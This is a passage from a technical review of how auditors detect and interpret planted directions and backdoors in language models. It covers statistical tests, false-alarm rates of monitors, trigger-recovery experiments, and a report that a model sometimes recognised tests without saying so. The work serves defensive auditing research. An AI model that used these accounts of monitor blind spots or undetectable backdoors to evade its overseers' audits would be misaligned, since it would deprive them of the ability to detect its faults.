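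An auditor who knows the normal mean can also check whether the average activation has moved away from it. Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau (2015), in *Multidimensional two-component Gaussian mixtures detection*, analyse this test for the same mixture of normal and shifted inputs. They multiply the squared length of the average by n. The result has a standard deviation of about 90 without an anomaly, and the anomaly adds nε²a² to it. The table compares the two approaches.

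| Share of inputs shifted | Size of shift | Inputs before the leading component is informative | Inputs for the mean test to reach three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 67,000 | 109,000 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 6.6 million | 10.9 million |
| 1% | 1 | 42 million | 2.7 million |
| 100% | 1 | Never | 270 |

The two criteria differ, so small differences between the columns mean little, but the mean test is clearly better for weak shifts. It is also the only one of the two that works when every input is shifted, because a constant shift doesn't change the variance. Its weakness is that a different mix of topics also moves the mean.

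Other statistics may do better on rare shifts. Laurent and colleagues prove that no test can beat theirs by more than a constant factor for shifts of bounded size, but for shifts as large as 5 the factor is so extreme that the proof rules out almost nothing. One alternative is to average fourth powers instead of squares, which gives more weight to extreme values. Shifting 0.1% of inputs by 5 raises the variance along u by 2.5% but the average fourth power by about 26%. *Detection and Feature Selection in Sparse Mixture Models* (2014) discusses tests that search for a direction in this way. However, averages of fourth powers are erratic, and the performance the paper could guarantee for such a test fell well short of the theoretical limit.

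A candidate direction helps far more than a better statistic. Suppose the auditor has taken u from the weight difference and projects 10,000 inputs onto it, and ten of those inputs are shifted along u by 5 standard deviations. About eight of the ten should score above 4, along with an average of 0.3 normal inputs. Without the candidate, PCA would need millions of inputs to find the same anomaly.

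### The same inputs in two models

The last row of the table applies to the average activation difference between a reference model and a suspect model with a constant shift. Subtraction cancels much of the variation between texts, so the remaining noise is usually smaller than the variation in the activations. In units where that noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, 270 pairs are enough to detect a shift of length 1 at three standard deviations.

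They are not enough to locate it. The average of n differences consists of the shift plus noise with a squared length of about d/n, so its cosine with the true direction is about

1/√(1 + d/n)

This is 0.25 for 270 pairs, 0.84 for 10,000 (the number of passages in the Activation Difference Lens) and 0.95 for about 38,000. An auditor who stops as soon as he notices the shift will therefore have a vector that is mostly noise. If he tries to interpret it or steer with it, he may wrongly conclude that the direction has no meaning or effect.

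### Where real activations differ

Real activations do not vary equally in all directions. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured this with the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances along the principal components divided by the sum of the squared variances. The ratio equals the number of dimensions if all the variances are equal, and 1 if all the variation lies along one direction. In small transformers with 768-dimensional activations, it dropped to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more in the last.

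Unequal variance can make a meaningless direction easier to find. Suppose ten of the 4,096 coordinates have variance 100 because ordinary text uses them heavily, and the rest have variance 1. A shift of 5 along one of the ten is half a standard deviation. A random direction lies almost entirely in the other coordinates, so the same shift along it is about five standard deviations. The auditor needs to know the normal covariance to benefit from this difference. Without it, the leading principal components will be the ten high-variance coordinates.

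The usual remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that normal inputs vary equally in all directions. The auditor must estimate the covariance matrix from trusted inputs, and if there are fewer of those than coordinates, the matrix lacks the inverse that whitening needs. The estimation error also depends on d/n, the ratio of coordinates to trusted inputs, so the auditor needs roughly as many trusted inputs as suspect ones to find a faint difference in variance. Thousands of tokens from one document provide less information than thousands of separate texts, because neighbouring tokens have related activations.

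Bandeira and colleagues describe another remedy, shuffling each coordinate's values across the inputs. This destroys any structure the coordinates share, so directions that vary more in the real data than in any shuffled copy are probably not noise. But in a language model, ordinary concepts would pass this test too. *EigenTrack* (2025), which applies the spiked covariance model to language-model activations to detect invented answers, also finds structure by comparing the activations with random noise. Most of that structure will be harmless, so an auditor still needs trusted inputs.

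Chance resemblances between directions can also be larger than the simplified model predicts. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers tend to write partly opposite vectors in five of seven model families. If the layers' outputs were independent normal vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine below −0.1 would be about six standard deviations from zero. When they assumed independent draws from each layer's measured outputs, a typical case of opposition was only about three standard deviations from zero. Because of this opposition, the next layer may also cancel part of a direction, so an auditor who tests only one layer could miss it.

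### Testing many directions

Testing every layer can also produce many false alarms. An auditor who checks 4,096 directions in each of 32 layers at 20 checkpoints runs about 2.6 million tests. If he flags every result more than three standard deviations from the mean, he should expect about 7,100 false alarms from noise alone.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% chance over 2.6 million tests, the alarm level rises to 5.6 standard deviations. This level is practical because detecting a constant shift along a known direction takes only about three and a half times as many inputs as it does at three standard deviations. But the calculation assumes normally distributed noise, and real activations produce extreme values much more often. The tests are also not independent. For example, Sun and colleagues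 showed that massive activations persist through the intermediate layers, so an alarm that repeats in twenty layers may have a single cause.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because they had not corrected for the number of regions tested. The paper deliberately repeats this mistake with a version of BERT, an older language model, that has random weights and so has learned nothing. Across 300 film reviews, several principal components in its layers appeared to have statistically significant correlations with whether the review was positive. Correction should remove these results, but the paper warns of harder cases in which an effect is larger than chance but no larger than in a random network. Auditors can therefore add a network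 with random weights to their controls, though a harmless fine-tune is still the closer match for effects of training.

An auditor who expects many real findings can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those he reports. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this for SAE features with knockoffs, artificial copies of each feature that preserve the correlations between features but have no link of their own to the outcome. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the outcome sufficiently better than its copy. The paper reports 129 discoveries at a false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 or fewer should be false on average. The method needs labelled data for a particular task, so it suits an auditor who is checking candidate features for a known behaviour better than one who doesn't know what to look for.

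Choosing a direction and testing it on the same data is even more misleading than running many tests. Suppose the auditor averages 10,000 activation differences that contain only noise, and the average has a length of about 0.64. If he projects the same differences onto the direction of that average, their mean projection is also about 0.64, with an apparent standard error of 0.01. This looks like a shift of 64 standard errors, although there is no real shift.

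Laurent and colleagues avoid this in one of their tests by estimating a direction from the first half of the sample and projecting only the second half onto it. In the example, the mean projection would be close to zero. If there were a real shift of length 1, the estimate from 5,000 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.74 with it, and the other 5,000 would show a shift of more than 50 standard deviations. Splitting the data therefore removes the false alarm with little loss of sensitivity.

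### Rare anomalies and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if anomalies are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million inputs are anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of the normal ones. It raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false alarms, because it averages over all possible alarm levels, including ones that would flag half of all normal inputs. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 on a related task, detecting when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. With attacks in 2% of cases and an alarm level meant to catch 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. With attacks in 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. It also flagged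 39% of harmless cases chosen to be difficult, compared with 12% of ordinary cases.

Monitors that use activations can miss many targets even when their AUROC is high. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combined activations with observable behaviour had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of its targets when the false-alarm rate was limited to 5%. That limit is still far too high for an anomaly that occurs once in a thousand inputs, because it allows about 50 false alarms for each anomaly.

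A detector with many false alarms can still help to locate a direction. In the example with 900 true and 9,990 false alarms, anomalies make up 8% of the flagged inputs, compared with 0.1% of all inputs. If each anomaly is a shift of 5 and the false alarms are otherwise typical of normal inputs, the number of inputs PCA needs falls from 6.6 million to about 1,100. The auditor has 10,890 flagged inputs, so he could find a direction that PCA would have missed in the full million. However, the false alarms will also share whatever made the detector flag them, and the leading component may reflect that instead. He could check this by running the detector on fresh trusted inputs and projecting the ones it flags onto that component.

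### What fast algorithms can find

The data may contain enough information to reveal a direction that no known algorithm can find in a reasonable time. Statisticians call this a statistical-computational gap. The standard example is sparse PCA, in which the unknown direction has only k nonzero coordinates.

With unlimited computing time, an auditor could test every set of k coordinates out of d for unusual variance. The number of inputs needed for this search grows like k log(d/k), compared with k² log d for the known fast methods, or d for ordinary PCA. For k = 20 and d = 4,096, these expressions are about 106, 3,300 and 4,096. Ignoring constant factors, the exhaustive search would need roughly one-thirtieth as many inputs as the fast methods, but it would have to test about 7 × 10⁵³ sets. *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012), by Quentin Berthet and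 Philippe Rigollet, describes this difference and suggests that it may be unavoidable for fast methods.

Methods for sparse directions would help an auditor find a direction confined to a few coordinates, as massive activations are. They offer no advantage for a random direction, because it involves nearly all 4,096 coordinates.

Nobody has proved that the gap is unavoidable. The main argument that it is, from Berthet and Rigollet's *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013), is that a fast algorithm for sparse PCA below the known limit would also solve the planted clique problem. That problem is to find a group of points that are all connected to one another, hidden in a network whose other connections are random. In a network of a million points, an exhaustive search could find a hidden group of slightly more than 40, but the known fast algorithms need a group whose size is proportional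 to the square root of the number of points, which is 1,000 here. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) is one of the later papers that extended Berthet and Rigollet's argument.

The planted clique assumption still stood in September 2026, when Kunisky and Mao published *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*. Their method finds groups of about 0.33√n points in roughly the time it takes to multiply two matrices, whereas the best nearly linear-time algorithm needed about 0.61√n. In the example, that is about 330 points instead of 610. This improves the constant factor, but there was still no known polynomial-time algorithm for groups that grow more slowly than √n. (An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.)

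Another source of evidence has become weaker. Researchers often judge a problem hard if no low-degree polynomial in the data can separate signal from noise. A general conjecture held that, for noisy and suitably symmetric problems, no polynomial-time algorithm could then do so either. In July 2026, Mao disproved it in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* by constructing a family of networks that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish at all from random ones, but that a fast algorithm can recognise. The construction does not give a faster method for sparse PCA. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) lists sparse PCA and planted clique among the many problems for which the low-degree test has correctly predicted the known limits. But the test is no longer a general rule, so *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing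 Problems* (2026) treats its own low-degree results as conjectural evidence about other algorithms.

A similar gap may affect rare shifts that are not sparse. Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension*, review the problem of sorting inputs into K groups of similar size whose centres are at least a distance Δ apart. The number of inputs needed grows like dK log(K)/Δ⁴ with unlimited computing time and like dK²/Δ⁴ at the PCA threshold. If we treat each group's share, 1/K, as ε, the second number is about 20 times the first for a 1% anomaly and 145 times the first for a 0.1% anomaly. This is only an analogy, because finding one rare group among normal inputs is a different problem, and the formulas omit constant factors. With enough inputs, fast methods based on higher moments can also separate closer groups than PCA can.

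In certain classes of neural networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*).

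## Putting a direction into words

After locating a direction, an auditor still has to find out what it does, usually by turning it into words or example texts and looking for a common theme. Every method for doing this produces some output for any vector, even a random one, so an output does not show that the direction has a meaning.

### What goes in and what comes out

The logit lens, an older method, applies the model's unembedding directly to a direction, ignoring how the later layers would transform it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a newer method from Anthropic, first multiplies the direction by a matrix that approximates the average effect of those layers. Some of the text positions in this average contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, fit a separate matrix to each cluster of similar activations and largely discard the clusters that give poor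 readings.

Steering and Patchscope, which inserts the direction into a short prompt, also show what the direction promotes. Corpus search shows what activates the direction by returning the passages whose activations point most closely along it. For a backdoor, corpus search therefore suits the direction that detects the trigger, and the other methods suit the direction that produces the response.

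More recent methods train a language model to interpret activations. An activation oracle takes another model's activations and a question, and answers in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) gives the example of a model trained to play Taboo by helping the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. From that model's activations, the oracle identified both the aim of the game and the secret word. Oracles learn from questions and answers about texts, classification tasks, and predicting the tokens before or after a given activation.

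A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need example answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the audited model together. One turns an activation h into a description D(h), and the other turns the description back into an activation R(D(h)). Training reduces the reconstruction error

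‖h − R(D(h))‖²

A description counts as good if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it. This objective doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, although they found that the descriptions became more informative during training. The description could also omit a small planted direction. One NLA for the open model Qwen3.6-27B recovers about 75% of the variance in the model's activations, so a direction that contributes 1% of the variance could easily be in the 25% that the NLA misses.

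A maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM) takes a direction and writes text meant to activate it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues started from a copy of Qwen3.6-27B and trained it on eight million pairs of directions and texts. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos( v, hₜ(x) )

where v is the direction, x is the generated text, and hₜ(x) is the activation of the original model when it reads token t. For activations from unseen web pages, a single generated text reached an average cosine of 0.76 with the target after centring. The best match in ten million tokens of real text averaged 0.57.

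For random directions, the generated texts averaged only 0.05. Corpus search did little better, with a best match of about 0.065 in 320 million tokens. Apparently no ordinary text strongly activates a random direction in a clean model, so a better search would not help much. But if training has made a suspect model write along that direction, some or all texts will activate it, so an auditor should run the corpus search on the suspect model as well as the reference model.

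De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared several of these methods on steering vectors with known meanings. Another language model, acting as judge, read eight texts from one method and chose among ten descriptions, so guessing would score about 10%. For the J-lens, the judge read a short summary of the top ten tokens instead.

| Source of the texts | 334 text concepts | 119 persona behaviours |
|---|---|---|
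| MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| J-lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Corpus search | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Untrained copy of the model | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| MAEM texts for a different vector | 0.0% | 4.0% |

These scores are high partly because the right answer was always on the list, and an auditor has no such list. The ranking also depends on the task. In another test, the methods had to name a concept that a passage implied but never stated. The NLA named it in 48.0% of cases, the MAEM in 28.4%, the J-lens in 10.8%, corpus search in 8.8% and Patchscope in 2.9%. Patchscope did worst on this test but beat the logit lens on the average activation differences of Minder and colleagues, so an auditor has good reason to try more than one method.

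### Themed triggers and three-digit codes

All the vectors in those tests had a meaning. The 48 backdoors of De Schamphelaere and colleagues allow a comparison with directions that respond to something arbitrary. Each backdoor is a rank-1 adapter in one feed-forward block. One of its directions detects the trigger, and the other writes the payload, the words that the backdoor adds to the model's output. The trigger is a common word in 32 of the backdoors and a three-digit code in the other 16. For example, "Norway" produces "rage, hate, destroy", and 802 produces "serotonin, neurotransmitter, mood". The word-triggered backdoors fired on 97.7% of new prompts with their trigger and on 2.0% of control sentences, and the numeric ones were about as reliable.

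The researchers gave each direction to the MAEM, took 16 texts of 32 tokens, and counted how many contained the trigger or at least one payload word. They also tried the average change the adapter caused in the activations at the trigger. For corpus search, they used the 16 best-matching passages out of ten million.

| Direction | What the text should name | MAEM, themed | MAEM, numeric | Corpus, themed | Corpus, numeric |
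|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the trigger | Trigger | 69% | 0% | 49% | 5% |
| Writes the payload | Payload | 85% | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| Activation difference at the trigger | Payload | 89% | 21% | 16% | 1% |

The controls rule out lenient scoring. Texts written for one backdoor named another backdoor's target at most 2% of the time, and MAEM texts for random directions never named a payload.

The themed results overstate how well the method would work in an audit. Reversing both vectors of a rank-1 adapter leaves its effect unchanged, so an auditor can't tell from the weights which way each direction points. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried both ways and kept the better result, which required knowing the trigger. Across both ways, 35% of the texts named the themed trigger and none named the codes. An auditor would still probably notice a word that appeared in a third of the texts.

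The two sets of backdoors differ in more than whether their triggers have a meaning, so comparing them doesn't establish that a direction must have a meaning to be readable. They also differ, among other things, in the text around the trigger in training. Each themed trigger appeared in sentences about its own subject, while the codes appeared in a wide variety of unrelated sentences. These surrounding sentences can make the same kind of trigger readable or unreadable. In an earlier run, the themed triggers all shared a single sentence pattern, and the MAEM recovered only 5 of 16. For the trigger "lighthouse", it wrote about volcanoes, which were the payload. With sentences from each trigger's own subject, it named 22 of 32 triggers in at least half the texts.

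The numeric adapters also had to ignore codes that differed by one digit, so their detecting directions had to be far more specific than a general concept of Norway. About a quarter of the MAEM's texts for these directions contained a number, and they tended to be about equations, sums or running totals. Under the equally strict scoring, none of this counted as success, but an auditor might guess from it that the trigger was numeric and could then quickly try all thousand three-digit codes.

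The payload results are the best evidence that something other than meaning is involved. Serotonin and mermaids are ordinary topics, yet the MAEM named the numeric backdoors' payloads only 21% of the time. Giving credit for the right topic without the exact words raised this to 31%, so strict scoring explains only a small part of the failure. Distortion at the digits from the feed-forward block's input-dependent rescaling of the written vector doesn't seem to explain it either, because the activation difference includes this rescaling and also gave 21%. The cause might be the choice of payloads or the different training data. A cleaner experiment would install each payload twice, once behind a common word and once behind a code, with matching sentences and equally close near misses.

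### Correct readings that fail the check

One advantage of a MAEM is that an auditor can run its texts through the audited model and measure whether they activate the direction. This works for the directions that detect themed triggers, where the best of the 16 texts had an average cosine of 0.23, far above the 0.065 that corpus search found for random directions.

For the directions that write themed payloads, the best texts had an average cosine of only 0.066. Passages from corpus search scored higher, at 0.088, but almost none of them named the payload, so an auditor who ranked texts by cosine would have preferred the wrong ones. Searching more text raised the cosine but left the share of passages that named the payload about the same.

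A likely reason is that the writing direction prepares the model to produce the word "rage", and reading "rage" in a finished text may not create the same activation. The MAEM may have learned to recover what an injected vector promotes as well as what activates it. Steering is the better check for this kind of direction: the auditor can add it to the audited model and see whether the words in the proposed reading become more likely.

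### Features that generated texts do not activate

The MAEM also fails on some ordinary SAE features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave it the directions of 512 features it had not seen in training and had it write 64 texts for each. For 6.5% of the features, none of the 64 texts activated the feature. With eight texts per feature, it failed on about 11%.

Most failures involved rare features. In a larger sample of about 2,000 features, eight texts were enough to activate 42% of the rarest tenth and 74% of the next tenth, compared with 91% to 98% of the more common ones. Success also varied with the kind of feature. A labeller who did not know the results sorted the features by what their activating passages had in common.

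| What the feature depends on | Share that eight texts failed to activate |
|---|---|
| A template | 37.7% |
| A copy of earlier text | 34.4% |
| Formatted numbers | 27.3% |
| A position in a list or table | 25.2% |
| A named entity | 14.2% |
| A word | 4.5% |
| A topic | 1.6% |

Most of these features are easy for a person to describe. "The third entry in a list" is a clear pattern, though it has no topic. To activate this feature, a text must already contain at least two list entries, and the direction may carry no information about them. If a trained model fails to put a direction into words, that is therefore weak evidence that the direction has no describable function.

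Ordinary text can activate these features. The ones the MAEM missed fired a median of 2,760 times in 61 million tokens. Another language model, given 16 of a feature's activating passages instead of its direction, wrote texts that activated 84.5% of the rarest quarter of features, compared with 62.4% for the MAEM. Training the MAEM on passages for the features it had missed made it succeed on 26 of them but fail on 304 others that it had previously activated.

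De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that some features are hard for any model to read from a single direction, because the direction does not determine the context in which the feature fires. If so, NLAs and activation oracles should also fail more often on the same features. Nobody seems to have tested this. The damage from further training suggests that more examples of the same kind are not enough, but that evidence comes from one metamodel with one training objective. An oracle that received activations from several tokens of a list might do better, because it would have some of the missing context.

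This weakness matters in an audit because a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger is likely to be rare and may depend on an exact format. Corpus search is slower than a MAEM, but its best passage activated the direction more strongly than the MAEM's best text for most SAE features and for the directions that detect triggers. It also returns real passages, so an auditor can look for a pattern in their structure.

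### Working backwards from a known behaviour

Sometimes the auditor can guess the harmful behaviour and wants to know what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* but left out arbitrary triggers such as "abc123" because they considered these less relevant to faults that arise naturally. They also expected meaningful triggers to be easier to find, since the model probably represents the concept somewhere between reading the trigger and producing the behaviour.

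The simplest method uses harmless prompts to compute which small change in the activations would most increase the probability of the backdoor's reply, then lists the SAE features whose directions best match that change. A stronger method trains a steering vector, built from only a few SAE features, to make the model give the reply. In both cases, the labels of the selected features serve as the description of the direction.

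The methods worked on three toy backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused any request about fruit, and another gave a fixed reply when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The third responded to astrology combined with prophetic language. Hua designed the third backdoor, and Qin had to find its trigger knowing only the reply. The top features included astrological signs and divine guidance, among several unrelated ones, and Qin identified the trigger by testing prompts that combined them. The replies helped somewhat, since the astrology model's was a complaint about pseudoscience. But for the fruit-refusal model, the first three words of the reply, "I won't answer", were enough to recover the trigger.

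Two more realistic tests failed. Qin and colleagues trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then searched for peanuts starting from a warning about bananas. They also asked the ordinary Llama model to name two moons and searched for Mars starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos". In both cases, the trained vectors produced the right behaviour, but their main features were unrelated to peanuts or Mars. Listing features by the simpler method did find one about Martian minerals at one of three layers, along with others for biblical characters and waste.

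Qin and colleagues, who have stopped pursuing the project, suggest that realistic mechanisms may be harder to reverse, or that the fixed reply may be a poor target because the model would have worded it differently. More generally, a vector trained to produce an effect need not use the mechanism by which the model usually produces it. With thousands of dimensions, many vectors can produce "Phobos and Deimos" without representing Mars. An auditor who cannot read such a vector should not assume that the suspect model learned it. He can check whether the model's activations move along the vector when the behaviour occurs on its own.

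### Fluent but false readings

A trained describer's failures can look like findings because it writes in sentences, whereas a list of unrelated tokens is easy to recognize as a failure. In one test by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, a prompt asked about the ocean beside the country famous for Carnival, meaning Brazil. The MAEM wrote a fluent passage about holidays in Jamaica, and none of its eight texts named Brazil.

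NLA texts described SAE features poorly. A judge was given an NLA's text for a feature and had to tell passages that activated the feature from passages that did not. It was right 53.3% of the time, barely more than the 50.4% it scored with a description of the wrong feature. With descriptions that another model wrote from real activating passages, it was right 81.0% of the time. For a feature that fires on "perpetuate", one of the four NLA texts was about a travel guide in question-and-answer form. This is a somewhat unfair test, because the NLA was trained to describe whole activations rather than feature directions. But the directions that auditors find in weight changes or activation differences differ from its training data in much the same way.

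Agreement between samples is a poor test of whether the MAEM can activate a feature. The eight MAEM texts for a feature had a median similarity of 0.80 when the MAEM could activate the feature and 0.77 when it could not. When the MAEM failed, it usually wrote coherent text about something related.

Researchers also disagree about how much of a description comes from the audited model and how much from the describer. Millicent Li and colleagues raise the issue in the title of *Do activation verbalization methods convey privileged information?* (2026). *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies text inversion as one source of confusion, in which the oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text using its own general knowledge.

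One of the implied-concept tests shows how this could happen. The passage mentioned a ration book, a man's photograph, and letters that stopped after a telegram, and the unstated concept was war. The MAEM wrote about letters in a drawer and a man who didn't come back from the war. The audited model may already have represented war, or the MAEM could have recovered only the letters and the telegram from the activation and inferred the rest.

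Text inversion should matter less for a direction averaged over thousands of unrelated passages, because such a direction has no single source text to reconstruct. The describer can still turn a faint resemblance into a complete story, and if the direction has no semantic content, any specific details in that story come from the describer.

Several controls help to separate a real reading from an invented one:

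- **Shuffled directions.** The auditor scores the texts for one direction against the proposed meaning of another. In the steering-vector test, this reduced the MAEM's accuracy to 0% and 4.0%, so the texts did depend on the vector.
- **Random directions.** The auditor mixes random vectors with the real one, and a judge who doesn't know which is which rates how specific and consistent the readings are. It is not enough that random vectors fail to produce one expected word, because they may produce other stories that are equally convincing.
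- **The same text in two models.** The auditor gives the describer activations from the reference model and the suspect model on identical passages. Text inversion affects both descriptions, so a repeated difference between them is more likely to reflect the training.
- **A test on the audited model.** The auditor uses the reading to predict which new passages will activate the direction, or what steering with it will do, and then measures the result.

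Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a similar approach when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. NLA descriptions suggested that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so, and the researchers supported this with other methods. They also found that automated auditors were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model when they had NLAs.

Anthropic already makes regular use of tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain models completely towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. The team sees progress on these translation tools, among other areas, and Anthropic runs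 monitors based on them. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the primary defence.

### Working with an unreadable direction

If no reading passes the controls, the auditor can still measure what the direction does. The most direct way is to remove it and compare the model's behaviour before and after. Setting the projection to zero can cause unrelated damage, as it does with massive activations, so it is safer to replace the projection with the reference model's value on the same text. Without a reference model, the auditor can use the projection's average over trusted inputs.

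The auditor can record changes in loss, next-token probabilities and their entropy on many kinds of text, since the measurements should not depend on a guess about the topic. Researchers learned this way that the nullspace features, which have no readable tokens, affect the model's confidence. The auditor should repeat each measurement with control directions, such as the differences between activations at random positions that Minder and colleagues used.

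Suppose removing a direction raises the loss by 0.02 per token on prompts with numbers and by 0.001 on everything else, while removing any of 64 control directions changes the loss on number prompts by at most 0.003. If the direction were no different from the controls, the chance that it would have the largest effect of the 65 would be 1 in 65. The auditor would therefore have evidence that the direction matters for numbers, even if every reading method had returned nonsense. If the auditor had found this effect by searching through many kinds of prompt, it would need to be confirmed on new prompts.

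The auditor can also check when the direction is active. Its projection may be constant, may rise only at the first token, or may jump on one input in ten thousand. A constant projection suggests a shift like the one in student models whose teachers were randomly steered. If the projection jumps only rarely, he can shorten each input that causes a jump until the jump disappears. This can reveal the exact string responsible, which no description of the direction would contain.

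An auditor could also trace the direction back to its source. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so an auditor could pick out the neurons that write most strongly along the unreadable direction and study the inputs that activate them. These neurons may be readable even if their combined output is not. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model. They report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, and they apply it to models with backdoors and subliminally learned traits.

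Adding the direction at increasing strength is less informative because, as with STIFLE's amplification, a high enough strength makes any model incoherent. The auditor therefore needs to compare the results with those from control vectors of the same length. If the direction damages the text at a much lower strength than the controls do, the later layers are unusually sensitive to it.

A developer may suppress the direction without learning what it means, by replacing the projection onto it with the reference model's value. This does little harm if the model performs equally well afterwards. The fault may remain, however, because the direction that best reveals a backdoor may not be the one that causes it, and training may have encoded the same behaviour along several directions. The developer should still record the original projection before replacing it, so that an unusual value can raise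 an alarm.
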